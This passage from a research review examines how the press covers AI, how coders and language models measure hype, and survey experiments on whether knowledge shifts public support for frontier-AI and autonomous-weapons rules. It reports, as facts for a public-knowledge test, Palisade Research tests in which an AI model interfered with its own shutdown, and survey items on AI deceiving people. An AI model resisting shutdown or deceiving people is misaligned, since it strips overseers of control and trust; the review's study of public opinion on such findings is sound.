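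*An Industry-Led Debate*, a 2018 Reuters Institute study by Brennen, Howard and Nielsen, covered eight months of AI reporting in six news outlets in Britain. Nearly 60% of the articles centred on industry products, initiatives or announcements. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities, according to the Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*. Brennen and his colleagues concluded that journalists often amplified self-interested claims about AI's value. This is a good reason to suspect exaggeration but doesn't establish it, because self-interested claims can be true.

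American newspapers, too, emphasised benefits more often when they quoted only people with a stake in the AI product under discussion. *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) used three trained coders to analyse 208 articles published in *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and *The Wall Street Journal* between July 2021 and June 2022. Intercoder reliability (alpha) was generally above 0.80. Of the 52 articles that quoted only people with a stake in the product, 71% mainly emphasised benefits, compared with 12% of the 41 that quoted no such people. Grandiose language was rare, and less common than complaints that AI had fallen short of earlier promises.

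ChatGPT came out five months after that sample ended, so the articles expressing disappointment with AI may now seem to underestimate it. But *The New York Times* was probably accurate when it wrote in 2021 that AI systems "can be clunky and erratic at times".

Studies of later coverage still find little uniform hype. Piper and Pearman compared outlets in North America, China, India and the Middle East from January 2022 to September 2024. They used language models to identify the moral of each story and found that North American articles stressed caution more often than the others did. Much of this difference came from the North American press being more negative in general. Adjusting for sentiment reduced the gap in cautionary morals from 15.1 percentage points to 5.0. About 33% of North American articles on AI were negative, compared with 41% of the same outlets' articles on other subjects.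 The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* likewise reports that newspapers in the United States, the Netherlands and Brazil were more critical between 2020 and 2023 than earlier accounts had suggested.

Another group of studies counts human-like language, which many critics consider a form of exaggeration. Cheng, Gligorić and colleagues (2024), in *AnthroScore*, hide a phrase such as "the system" and have a language model predict what belongs in the gap. The score is

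A = ln(P_human / P_non-human)

where P_human is the total probability of pronouns such as "he" and "she", and P_non-human is that of pronouns such as "it". If these are 0.30 and 0.10, A is ln 3, or about 1.1, which means that the sentence treats the system more like a person than a thing. Two of the researchers judged 400 sentences by hand without seeing the scores, reaching a kappa of 0.87 after two rounds. Sentences that they considered human-like tended to score higher. In 13,719 news headlines and opening lines about research papers, the average score was higher than in paper abstracts.

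A sentence can have a high AnthroScore without exaggerating. Cheng and colleagues' high-scoring examples include a sentence saying that large language models "don't actually think" and sometimes make things up. It scores high because thinking is something people do, even though the writer denies that models do it.

The press also seems to describe AI explicitly as having a mind fairly rarely. *Generative AI, large language models, and their agentic framing in news media* covers 18,032 articles from 15 outlets between 2022 and 2024, of which 1,631 were mainly about language models. Of those, 45.5% presented the model as something that acts, but only 8.8% described it as having human-like thoughts. The reliability scores (alpha) were 0.76 and 0.78, just below the usual standard. Some of the human-like descriptions were insults, such as calling chatbots "bullshitters". The count also depends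 on the method. *When Algorithms 'Think'*, a student thesis, found that AnthroScore picked up subtle metaphors, while a grammar-based method picked up sentences in which AI acts.

Other recent studies cover a wider range of countries and dates, but they too code how articles present AI. *AI hype through an African lens* (2026) examined 724 articles from 26 African countries, and *The Artificial Intelligence Narrative* covered 20,581 headlines from August 2024 to July 2025. *Framing Generative AI* (2026) analysed which effects of generative AI *The New York Times* and *The Wall Street Journal* discussed and whom they held responsible for ethical problems.

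An example of checking articles against facts has to come from a study of a different question. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) reports a manual review of 100 articles that a detector had classed as AI-generated and 100 it had classed as human-written. The reviewers found at least one invented claim, such as a false quotation or statistic, in 41% of the articles classed as AI-generated and 5% of those classed as human-written. The articles were general news, but the same procedure would work for claims about AI.

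| Study | Material | What it coded | Claims checked against facts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast and Horvitz | 8,000+ paragraphs, one US newspaper | Mood, hopes and concerns | No |
| Reuters Institute | Eight months, six UK outlets | Topics and sources | No |
| Cheng and colleagues | 13,719 headlines about research | Human-like wording | No |
| Vicsek and colleagues | 208 articles, three US newspapers | Benefits, costs and hype language | No |
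| *Generative AI, large language models, and their agentic framing in news media* | 18,032 articles, 15 outlets | Topics and human-like descriptions | No |
| Piper and Pearman | 12,924 articles, about 9,000 of them on AI | Morals and sentiment | No |
| *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* | 200 general news articles | Invented claims | Yes |

These studies therefore cannot show what share of press claims about AI are overstated or understated. They are evidence against the idea that journalists mostly repeat the industry's enthusiasm, at least in large newspapers since 2021.

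### Weapons, pictures and films

General studies of AI news reveal little about coverage of weapons because their categories are too broad. Fast and Horvitz counted robot soldiers, killer drones and other military dangers as one concern. Vicsek and colleagues grouped war with crime and security problems, which together came up in about 10% of articles. Neither count measures how often journalists mistake software that recommends targets for a weapon that attacks them.

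The political scientist Charli Carpenter, who followed the campaign to ban autonomous weapons, wrote in *Friday Nerd Blegging* that journalists and independent bloggers did most of the science-fiction framing, not the campaign groups. For a later article, *Rethinking the Political Science Fiction Nexus*, Carpenter interviewed leading campaigners and observed their events. Such interviews can show how campaigners use fiction, but not how often newspapers use it.

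Pictures can exaggerate even when the text is accurate. Coders can record whether a picture shows the system in the article, another real weapon, an invented humanoid robot or a film still. They can also record whether a person appears to be in control. A *Terminator* still above an accurate article about target-recommendation software would count as a mismatch, because the software has no body and doesn't fire weapons. Researchers should report mismatches separately from false statements, because a picture contains no explicit statement.

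For fiction, researchers can record whether the machines in a film choose targets, whether anyone can stop them, and whether they make mistakes, then compare this with what real systems could do when the film came out. It makes little sense to code a film about a robot army as overstated, because the film doesn't claim that such armies exist. The sample should come from a list of the most-watched films, because researchers who choose from memory will think of the famous killer robots and miss films in which a computer gives bad advice.

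### Coding with language models

A language model can code thousands of articles cheaply, but it is least reliable at the kind of judgement an accuracy study needs. *Computational frame analysis revisited* (2025) finds that models do well on mechanical tasks and worse on nuanced classification. Identifying articles about AI is fairly mechanical, but it takes nuanced judgement to decide whether "the drone can operate autonomously" refers to flying or choosing targets.

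The choice of model and prompt can also change a study's conclusion. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) examined statistical conclusions that researchers might draw from model-coded texts. In 96.3% of cases, at least one combination of model and prompt led to a wrong conclusion. With only the best models, the figure was 66.5%. At least one combination also almost always led to the right conclusion, but researchers can't tell which one without comparing the results with human coding. Someone who keeps trying prompts until the result looks interesting can therefore easily find a false effect.

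Piper and Pearman reduced this risk by writing eight versions of their prompt, choosing one at random for each article, and giving it to two models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Human raters judged 96% of GPT-4o's keywords and 82% of Gemini's at least moderately relevant. But the overlap between the two models' top ten keywords was 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1. Two different keywords can both be relevant to a story, so judging relevance was an easier test than checking whether people would have chosen the same keywords.

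Models can also introduce the exaggeration that researchers want to measure. Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings* describes a test of ten models on 4,900 summaries, in which six systematically overstated the original claims. For example, "The treatment was effective in this study" might become "The treatment is effective." Asking for more accuracy made the exaggeration more frequent. The test used older models, and the risk is easy to avoid. A model that extracts claims should copy the exact sentence, and researchers should automatically check the copies against the article. The model also needs the dated answer key, or it may judge a 2026 article by what it learned about AI in 2024.

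To validate a model's codes, researchers have people code a random sample of the material without seeing the model's codes. Suppose the model catches 80% of overstated claims but also flags 10% of claims that are not overstated. If it then flags 360 of 2,000 new claims, or 18%, the true share of overstated claims, s, can be estimated from 0.18 = 0.80s + 0.10(1 − s). This gives an s of about 11%, which means that nearly half of the flagged claims are false alarms.

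This correction is accurate only if the model's error rates are measured accurately. A random sample of 100 claims would contain about 11 overstated ones, far too few to measure what share of them the model catches. Researchers can have people code extra claims that the model has flagged and give those claims less weight in the calculation. They also need separate error rates for each group they compare. For example, if the model misreads sarcasm, an outlet that often mocks AI hype may appear to exaggerate the most.

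### Whether exposure changes views

The best-known test for AI weapons is a survey experiment by Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter, published in 2018 and described by them in Good Authority, a political science publication. Supporters of autonomous weapons had accused campaigners of frightening the public with science fiction, for example by calling the weapons "killer robots". Young and Carpenter asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans what they thought of autonomous weapons and which films and series they had seen from a list of popular science fiction, including several that featured killer robots.

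The researchers tested whether calling the weapons "killer robots" or reminding people of science fiction changed their answers. They compared answers to questions with and without the label, and asked half the sample about films before the questions on weapons and the other half afterwards. Neither the label nor the reminder had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. Carpenter had found the same for the label in an earlier survey. Support for a campaign to ban the weapons also stayed the same when the question used its actual name, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots.

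Young and Carpenter found that people who had seen a lot of science fiction were more likely to oppose autonomous weapons. Asking about films first strengthened the opposition, but only among the heaviest viewers. Few people mentioned science fiction when they explained their fears in their own words, and Young and Carpenter concluded that most of the opposition came from concerns about the weapons themselves.

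The experiment is good evidence against a large effect of the label or the reminder, but not against a small one. With 500 people in each half, a difference of up to about six percentage points on a yes-or-no question could be due to chance. The finding about heavy viewers is weaker. People chose which films to watch over the years, so the same interests or worries may have led them both to science fiction and to opposition. The reminder was assigned at random, but its effect appeared only in a small group, where chance results are more likely. The experiment also measured attitudes, not knowledge of what current weapons can do.

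*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested human-like wording directly in a more recent experiment, with Americans recruited online between January and May 2026. Participants answered questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages of edited articles about either language models or recommendation systems. Where one version of the articles said that nobody understands "how they think", the other had "the mechanisms behind them". The researchers had 815 responses after excluding people who failed a reading test.

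When Hou and colleagues combined the two technologies, the evidence favoured no effect of the wording on 12 of 13 outcomes, including whether humans might lose control of AI. The evidence was inconclusive on the remaining outcome, whether AI will match human teachers.

Another 97 people, included in the total, read articles warning of catastrophic risks. Afterwards they viewed AI's effect on society more negatively and had less confidence in safety testing. Hou and colleagues found strong evidence for both changes using Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit an effect and no effect. The data fitted a change in confidence about 37 times better than no change, and a change in views of AI's effect on society more than 147,000 times better. The results on losing control of AI were inconclusive.

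The content of an article therefore seems to matter more than whether it describes AI in human terms. But Hou and colleagues measured the change in the group that read the warnings without comparing it to a group that read something else. Some participants may have guessed what the researchers expected. Nobody tested how long the changes lasted, and the questions covered opinions and forecasts, not knowledge of what AI can do.

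### From headlines to beliefs

An exaggerated claim can be common in the press and persuade few people. To use invented figures, suppose that 30% of articles about AI contain a particular exaggerated claim, and that in a given month 40% of adults read two articles about AI and the rest read none. The chance that a reader sees the claim is 1 − 0.7², or 51%, so about 20% of adults see it. If a quarter of them notice and accept it, coverage has persuaded 5% of adults.

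A false belief can also be widespread even if the press rarely prints it. People may pick it up from films or friends, or infer it from their own use of a chatbot. When news and opinion match, people's opinions may have shaped the news they read, because editors choose stories that fit readers' existing worries and readers choose outlets they agree with. Vicsek and colleagues note that audiences rarely just adopt the way a newspaper presents an issue. Readers' education, values and experience of the subject also affect how they respond.

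Fast and Horvitz used *The New York Times* as a stand-in for public opinion. To test this assumption, they trained a program on the newspaper's paragraphs and applied it to Reddit posts about AI from 2010 to 2015. Mentions of losing control of AI rose in both places, but this doesn't show that the newspaper changed anyone's mind. Reddit users may have been discussing the same events, and someone who mentions a robot takeover may be making fun of the idea.

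A direct test would combine a content analysis with a knowledge test. Researchers could take a claim that coders found to be both common and overstated, such as "this drone picks its own targets". They would randomly assign people to read an article making the claim, a corrected version or an article on another subject, and then ask them who picks the drone's targets. Repeating the question a month later would show whether any error lasted. To study the effect of years of news and films, researchers would have to interview the same people repeatedly, record what they read and watch, and check whether changes in belief follow changes in exposure.

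## Whether mistaken beliefs change support for rules on frontier AI

In the few surveys that have measured both knowledge of AI and support for regulating it, people who know more are more likely to want rules. Correcting people's mistakes might still not raise support, because knowledgeable people also differ from others in age, education, politics and use of AI, and any of these could affect what they think of a rule.

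Suppose 80% of graduates and 60% of non-graduates support a rule, whatever they know about AI. If 70% of the high scorers on a knowledge test are graduates, 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 60 = 74% of high scorers support the rule. If 30% of the low scorers are graduates, 66% of low scorers support it. The eight-point gap is due entirely to education, so teaching the low scorers about AI would not close it.

Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing people who are alike in other ways. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) used a 2023 survey of 1,099 Americans to study support for slowing AI down and banning some kinds of it. It adjusted for gender, political orientation, race, income, education, and how often people came across AI or news about it. But researchers can adjust only for what they measured, and it is hard to know in advance what matters. *Understanding support for AI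 regulation* (2025) found in German data from 2023 that support for legal requirements depended strongly on political alignment. But *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026), which surveyed seven countries in December 2025, found no link between left-right ideology and support for regulation.

Statistical adjustment cannot settle whether people's beliefs about AI or their attitudes toward it came first. Learning that AI systems have deceived people may make someone want regulation, but someone who already distrusts AI companies may also read more about deception.

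### The information experiment

An information experiment avoids these problems because researchers choose at random who learns a fact. For example, an experiment could correct the mistaken belief that no AI system has ever interfered with an attempt to shut it down, which Palisade Research's tests contradict. This experiment would have five steps.

1. Ask everyone whether the statement is true and how sure they are.
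2. Tell a random half about the tests, in a sentence or two that name the source. Give the other half an unrelated fact of the same length.
3. Ask about the fact again, in different words, to check that the belief moved.
4. Ask both halves, in identical words, whether they support a specific rule, such as "The law should require an independent safety test of every new frontier model before its release."
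5. Repeat the questions about the fact and the rule a month or more later.

The two halves will be alike, on average, in education, politics and everything else, so a difference in their answers too large to be chance must come from the information. The third step is easy to leave out, but without it a result of "no effect" is ambiguous, because people may have learned the fact and decided it didn't matter, or never have believed it.

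Even a successful correction may change total support very little. Suppose that 55% of people hold the error, the information corrects 60% of them, and support for the rule rises by 10 percentage points among those who change their minds. Total support then rises by

0.55 × 0.60 × 10 = 3.3 points

Only 33% of the public has changed its belief. Another 45% never held the error, and the remaining 22% held it and kept it.

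Detecting an effect this small takes a large sample. If support is near 50%, researchers need about 3,600 people in each half of the sample for an 80% chance of finding a 3.3-point difference at the usual 5% significance level. They can survey fewer people if they analyse only those who held the error at the start, among whom support rises by 6 points. They would then need about 1,100 such people in each half, which means surveying roughly 4,000 people in total instead of 7,200.

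Researchers can also run the calculation backwards by dividing the 3.3-point change in support by the 0.33 change in belief, which gives 10 points for each person corrected. If only 10% had changed their belief, the same division would give an implausible 33 points. The information would probably also have affected support in some other way, for example by frightening people who already knew the fact or by hinting at which answer the researchers wanted. If half of the corrected people return to their old belief and their earlier level of support within a month, the change measured at follow-up shrinks to about 1.7 points.

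Correcting several errors at once can hide the effect of each. Suppose that 30% of people underestimate AI and another 30% exaggerate it, and that a campaign corrects half of each group. If support for rules rises by 10 points among those corrected in the first group and falls by 10 points among those corrected in the second, total support stays the same, because the changes of +1.5 and −1.5 points cancel out, even though 30% of the public is better informed. It is also unclear which corrections would lower support. Someone who learns that AI is less capable than they thought may see less need for rules, while someone who learns that it is less reliable may see more.

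### Support by knowledge score

In autumn 2025, Bryson Gillette surveyed American adults for the Future of Life Institute. The survey provides the most detailed comparison of how views on regulation vary with tested knowledge, though it is a cross-tabulation rather than an experiment. Respondents read descriptions of "expert-level" AI, which would work independently and match skilled human experts, and "superhuman" AI, which would far exceed the best humans at nearly all mental tasks.

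| View | High scorers | Moderate scorers | Low scorers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible human extinction is a good reason not to develop superhuman AI | 79% | 65% | 48% |
| Nobody should develop superhuman AI, or only after confirming that it is safe and controllable | 72% | 64% | 49% |
| The same for expert-level AI | 71% | 58% | 45% |
| Curing diseases is a good reason to develop expert-level AI | 91% | 83% | 68% |

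The 31-point gap on extinction is large, but the high and low scorers differ in more than knowledge. The high scorers were older, and 53% of them had a college education, compared with 22% of the low scorers. Lundgren and Tallberg found that support for regulating AI increases with age and education, so some gap would probably exist even if knowledge had no effect.

Inattention may also contribute, because people who hurry through a questionnaire tend to score badly on its factual items and give weak answers to the rest. Low scorers' responses varied little across items. Between 48% and 52% of them called each of six risks a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, and 51% to 59% called each of six benefits a good reason to develop it. But the average gap between high and low scorers was about 25 points on the risks and only 8 on the benefits. Carelessness alone should have produced more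 similar gaps.

A pollster who relied on self-rated knowledge would conclude that knowledge makes people want fewer rules, while test scores suggest the opposite. Support for unrestricted development was 39% among low scorers, 46% among people who rated their own knowledge as advanced or expert, and 52% among people who work in AI or machine learning. High scorers were not among the groups most likely to support it. People who call themselves experts are also more likely to work in technology and may have a financial interest in its growth.

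Most low scorers did not reject regulation. Of the approaches they rated, heavily regulated development had the most support, followed by an immediate pause until companies prove AI safe. Respondents rated each approach separately, so some people may have supported both heavy regulation and unrestricted development, which would suggest a tendency to agree regardless of the question.

The survey's sponsor, the Future of Life Institute, published an open letter in March 2023 calling for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful models. In October 2025, a few weeks after the survey, it released a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and a scientific consensus that it can be done safely. The sponsor's position may have influenced which risks the survey covered, though it doesn't make the figures wrong. The extinction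 question also doesn't measure how likely people think extinction is, since someone who considers it almost impossible can still agree that it would be a good reason to stop.

More specifically, the knowledge score may partly measure alarm. Respondents got a point for saying that AI can already deceive people and another for saying that it can already act to prevent its own shutdown. Someone who distrusts AI may give both answers without having heard of any evidence. Suppose two people each get 10 of the other 14 items right. If one distrusts AI and gives both answers, that person scores 12, which counts as high. If the other trusts AI and gives neither, that person scores 10, which counts as moderate. The person who distrusts AI is also more likely to oppose superhuman AI, so the score and opposition would rise together even if neither person had learned anything.

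Those two items are unlikely to explain the whole gap. They can add at most two points, and a low scorer with seven would need five more to join the high scorers. The answers are also correct, and it is reasonable for people who know about deception to be more worried. Bryson Gillette could test the objection by sorting respondents again using only the other 14 items and checking how much of the gap remains.

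Lundgren and Tallberg's knowledge test is less open to this objection. They asked 14,239 people three factual questions, whose answers were face recognition, the company Anthropic and deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video). Respondents who got all three right agreed more strongly than the rest that AI requires regulation. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for country, age, gender, education, income, occupation, ideology, trust in government and technology companies, and how risky people thought AI was. This is better evidence of a link than the raw American figures. However, the questions test whether people recognise names and terms, not whether they overestimate or underestimate what AI can do. Interest in the news might also lead people to know these names and to want regulation.

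In another part of the survey, respondents chose between pairs of invented proposals that varied at random in who would make the rules and whether the aim was safety or innovation. Highly educated people with high incomes and managerial or professional jobs put less weight on safety than others did, and more strongly preferred government rules to rules made by technology companies. A knowledge score that partly measures social position could therefore appear to raise support for one rule and lower it for another.

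### Experiments on risks, jobs and timelines

Experiments on frontier AI have mostly tested warnings or forecasts, not corrections of factual errors. The warnings and forecasts can change how people see AI, but their effects on policy views are smaller and less consistent.

The largest series of experiments tested whether talk of human extinction distracts people from AI's immediate harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran the three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing.

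The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. On a ten-point scale in the third experiment, the increase was 0.31, but it was no longer significant after adjustment for the number of tests. Worry about immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses did not fall consistently, and people still rated those harms as more likely than a catastrophe.

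The "capability" question was how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" a problem, which combines a forecast with a claim about ability. Hoes and Gilardi noticed a similar difficulty and added separate questions on likelihood and impact. Their second experiment also measured support for AI governance, but their article reports only how people rated risks and benefits. The article is good evidence that headlines can change perceptions of risk, but it doesn't show whether those changes affect support for any rule.

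*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a much larger change in beliefs among 89 people surveyed before and after a discussion of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* at Harvard in March 2026. Their median estimate of the probability that unimpeded AI development would lead to human extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. Agreement that reducing this risk should be a global priority rose only from 93% to 96%, because almost everyone already agreed. The survey had no comparison group, and people who choose to attend such an event are not typical of the public. The estimates were also forecasts, so nobody can judge their accuracy yet.

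The most relevant experiment on policy views is by the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang, who surveyed 2,440 American adults in March 2024, according to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025). Three groups read that experts expected AI to be able to replace workers in a wide range of professions by 2026, 2030 or 2060, with a different year for each group. A control group received no timeline. Everyone then estimated when AI would automate their own and other people's jobs, said how worried they were, and rated several policies.

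Reading shorter AI timelines did not increase support for limiting automation, funding job retraining or providing a universal basic income, according to the abstract of UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug* (2025). When the researchers combined the three groups that read a timeline, they found more concern about unemployment but no change in policy preferences. When they analyzed each group separately, only the 2060 timeline significantly increased this concern, perhaps because people found it more credible.

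Participants who read a forecast changed their estimates of when automation would arrive only slightly, and their policy views did not change. The experiment therefore shows that reading a forecast does little to policy views, but it is much weaker evidence about what would happen if people came to believe the forecast.

Political statements had more effect, at least for a while. In their 2024 survey of 11,418 people, Battiston and colleagues showed some respondents an invented politician's statement about AI and automation. Of those who read no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. A pessimistic statement about lost jobs and worse working conditions raised this by 6.7 percentage points, and a balanced one by 4.0. An optimistic statement lowered it by 2.6.

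The wish for intervention did not always extend to specific policies. All three statements, including the optimistic one, slightly increased support for constraints on big technology companies, a category that included stronger regulation of AI and social media. More intuitively, people who read the pessimistic statement were more likely to want a tax on robots than those who read the optimistic one. But the pessimistic statement did not make people more willing to sign a petition, and the other two made them about 3 points less willing.

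About two months later, Battiston and colleagues questioned 2,991 of the respondents again and found no remaining differences in policy views between the groups. The American presidential election and the collapse of the German government had happened in between and may have overwhelmed the statements' effect. The statements promised particular policies as well as describing AI's effects, so they are a good test of political rhetoric but a poor guide to what a plain factual correction would do.

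Experiments disagree about who responds most to new information. Heinrich and Witko (2025), in *Self-interest and preferences for the regulation of artificial intelligence*, gave people news about how technology would affect jobs. The news had a modest average effect on support for regulation, but people who knew more about technology responded strongly to the news about AI. Battiston and colleagues found that responses did not differ significantly by knowledge of AI. In the Harvard study, people with little previous familiarity responded most, with 60% raising their estimate of the risk and none lowering it. Among self-described experts, 20% lowered their estimate and none raised it.

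These results may be compatible. Newcomers can easily accept a higher probability from a speaker, but they may need some background knowledge to see what a fact implies for a law. If so, the people who know the least about AI would be the least likely to change their policy views when they learn more.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who want to mobilise the public, argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting engagement. They tested messages on 1,063 people and favour those about closer harms, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health. They aim to raise concern, which a message can do without making people's beliefs more accurate.

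No published experiment appears to have corrected a specific mistake about what frontier AI can do and then measured support for licensing, liability, disclosure, pre-release testing or a pause. In June, Bottan and Preuss (2026) registered a trial, *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, that comes closer than most because support for regulating AI is one of its main outcomes. They planned to show 1,500 people one of three videos, about how technology can replace workers, how it can make them more productive, or an unrelated economic theory. They have not posted results. Because the videos teach economics, even a clear result would not show the effect of correcting beliefs about what AI can do.

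### Corrections on other subjects

In research on other subjects, corrections have sometimes changed policy views and sometimes not. In *Political Ignorance and Collective Policy Preferences* (2001), the political scientist Martin Gilens told some Americans that the crime rate had fallen, and others that foreign aid took up less than one cent of every dollar the government spent. Those told about crime became less supportive of spending more on prisons, and those told about aid became less supportive of cutting it. The effects were stronger among people with more general political knowledge, which fits what Heinrich and Witko found about technology.

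Immigration is the best-known case of the opposite result. *The Muted Consequences of Correct Information about Immigration* (Daniel Hopkins, John Sides and Jack Citrin, 2019) reported seven survey experiments over 11 years. Americans greatly overestimated how many immigrants lived in the country. Giving them the correct figure lowered their estimates but hardly changed their attitudes to immigration. Hopkins and colleagues suggest that people's attitudes may lead them to overestimate the number, rather than the reverse.

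One explanation for the difference is that a fact affects a policy view only when it is part of the person's reason for holding that view. People who want to cut foreign aid because of its cost lose that reason when they learn how little it costs, but people who oppose immigration for cultural reasons still have theirs after learning that there are fewer immigrants than they thought. Presentation also matters, since the Illinois welfare study produced both kinds of result depending on how people received the correct figures.

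For AI, this suggests correcting beliefs that bear directly on a rule, rather than beliefs about details such as what LLM stands for. The fact that a model has disabled a shutdown mechanism in a test, for example, is a plausible reason to want testing before release. People who support strict rules because they distrust large companies may not change their minds whatever they learn about what AI can do. Before running an experiment, researchers could ask people in their own words why they support or oppose the rule, then correct the errors in those reasons.

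### Support after a briefing

Another way to study informed opinion is to brief all respondents before asking their views. In July and August 2025, the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation ran a "policymaking simulation" with 1,202 American adults from opt-in panels. Respondents read background on AI and its benefits and risks, including some experts' view that warnings about uncontrollable AI are exaggerated. They then judged arguments for and against several proposals before giving their final opinion. The program's *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) contains the simulation's full text.

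The first proposal would require tests before companies could release AI programs that make important decisions, such as who gets a loan, a job or medical cover. Respondents read five arguments on each side. Between 77% and 84% found each argument in favour convincing, and between 59% and 69% found each argument against convincing. For the opening argument on each side, the figures were 83% in favour and 60% against, so at least 43% of respondents must have found both convincing.

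In the end, 79% favoured the tests and 20% opposed them. Support was 78% for government audits of programs already in use, 74% for making companies tell the government on request how they trained their AI, and 80% for labels on deepfakes. Some of this support was lukewarm. On a scale from 0 to 10, 70% rated the testing proposal above the midpoint, and another 15% called it "just tolerable".

These results are good evidence that support for regulation does not depend on people being unaware of the case against it. But they can't show whether the briefing raised or lowered support, because everyone received it and nobody gave an opinion on the proposals beforehand. A random group that answered without the briefing would have shown the difference. The simulation also did not test what people believed before or after, so some of the 79% may still have been badly mistaken about AI. The testing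 proposal covers any AI that makes important decisions, including simple programs that score loan applications, so it is only partly a rule on frontier AI.

Support was lower among independents (63%) than among Republicans (84%) and Democrats (81%). Nearly half of independents had read or heard little or nothing about recent AI developments, compared with fewer than a third of each party's supporters. This pattern is consistent with information raising support, but it is equally consistent with independents being less interested in politics and less willing to back government action of any kind.

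### The effect of wording

How pollsters present a choice can change support by far more than correcting any mistaken belief is likely to. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) surveyed 1,007 likely American voters from opt-in panels in June. It asked about federal oversight of advanced AI in eight ways, and support ranged from 59% for national security tests of the most capable models to 78% for mandatory safety standards when the only alternative was no regulation.

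Support for a ban depended even more on the alternative. When voters were offered a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's, 63% chose it over no regulation, but 21% chose it over mandatory standards. In a similar pair of questions about allowing a data centre in the respondent's area, 57% supported banning it when the alternative was a data centre with no AI rules, and 38% when the alternative came with safety requirements and other protections. The ban was worded the same way in both questions.

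These voters may have been consistent, since a person can prefer standards to a ban and a ban to nothing. But the headline "63% of voters want to ban more powerful AI" would mislead readers about what the same voters prefer when standards are available. The descriptions also made some options more attractive than others. The stated aim of the standards was to stop AI from helping to create biological weapons or escaping human control, while the "no regulation" option left all responsibility for illegal activity with users.

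Comparing a briefed sample in one survey with an unbriefed sample in another is an unreliable way to measure how information affects support. Support for testing before release was 8 points higher after the Maryland briefing (79%) than in the AI Policy Institute's survey (71%), but the Maryland respondents had to choose between "favor" and "oppose", while about 16% of the AI Policy Institute's were unsure. Among the AI Policy Institute's respondents with an opinion, support was 71 ÷ (71 + 13), or about 85%, which is higher than in the Maryland survey. The proposals and the populations also differed.

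The next table shows how little experimental evidence exists for each kind of rule. The figure for government action in general comes from another survey, which the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) conducted in February and March.

| Rule | Support in surveys | Closest experimental evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | 79% after a briefing (Program for Public Consultation); 71% without one (AI Policy Institute) | None |
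| Licensing | 68% preferred a formal review like that for new drugs to a light touch (AI Policy Institute) | None |
| A pause or ban | 63% against no regulation; 21% against mandatory standards (AI Policy Institute) | Timelines did not change support for limiting automation (UC Merced) |
| Liability | Not asked directly; 62% found it convincing that existing liability law is enough (Program for Public Consultation) | None |
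| Disclosure | 74% for information on training; 80% for labels on deepfakes (Program for Public Consultation) | None |
| Government action in general | 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI (Annenberg Public Policy Center) | A pessimistic statement added 6.7 points, with no effect two months later (Battiston and colleagues) |

### Two readings of the evidence

On one reading, accurate knowledge increases support for rules. High scorers in the Bryson Gillette survey were more cautious than low scorers, and Lundgren and Tallberg found that knowledge was still linked to support after many adjustments. A plausible explanation is that people see more need for oversight when they learn what frontier AI can do. Many of the clearest public errors about it are underestimates, such as not knowing that it can deceive people.

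The other reading is that support is high regardless of what people know. Rutgers found in July 2026 that 59% of Americans wanted strict regulation and 25% wanted minimal regulation, although the average score on its knowledge test was only 48%. Support may also persist even when people's views of AI change greatly. Between late 2024 and summer 2026, confidence that AI acts in the public interest fell from 56% to 44% among Democrats and rose from 45% to 56% among Republicans, but 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans still wanted strict regulation in 2026. A breakdown of support by knowledge score would be a simple check on both readings, but Rutgers has not published one.

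Both readings can be partly right. Suppose knowledge explained the whole gap between knowledge groups in the Bryson Gillette survey, and a campaign raised everyone to the level of the high scorers. The share who would forbid expert-level AI, or allow it only after confirming that it is safe, would rise from 57% to 71%. For superhuman AI, it would rise from 64% to 72%. These changes are substantial, but a majority already held the cautious view in both cases. The real effect would probably be smaller, because age, education and attention explain some of the gap.

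Mistaken beliefs are therefore more likely to determine whether strict or costly rules have majority support than whether regulation in general does. The 3.3 points in the invented experiment would make no practical difference to a testing rule with 79% support, but they would turn 48% support for a pause into a narrow majority. Experiments that ask about pauses and licensing and state the costs would be more informative than another test of whether people think AI "requires regulation".

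## Whether mistaken beliefs change support for rules on autonomous weapons

Experiments on autonomous weapons come closer to testing the effect of factual beliefs than experiments on frontier AI do. In several of them, researchers gave randomly assigned groups different information about a weapon and asked whether they supported it. Information about the weapon's accuracy made a large difference. However, the experiments mostly measured support for using or developing a weapon, not support for a rule against it.

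### The rules and the UN talks

Surveys ask about three kinds of rule: an international ban on autonomous weapons, a requirement that a person approve any use of lethal force, and limits that AI companies place on military use of their models. One rule can allow a weapon that another prohibits. For example, a treaty that banned only weapons aimed at people could allow the Phalanx gun, which shoots at incoming missiles and aircraft, but a requirement that a person approve every shot would rule out its automatic mode.

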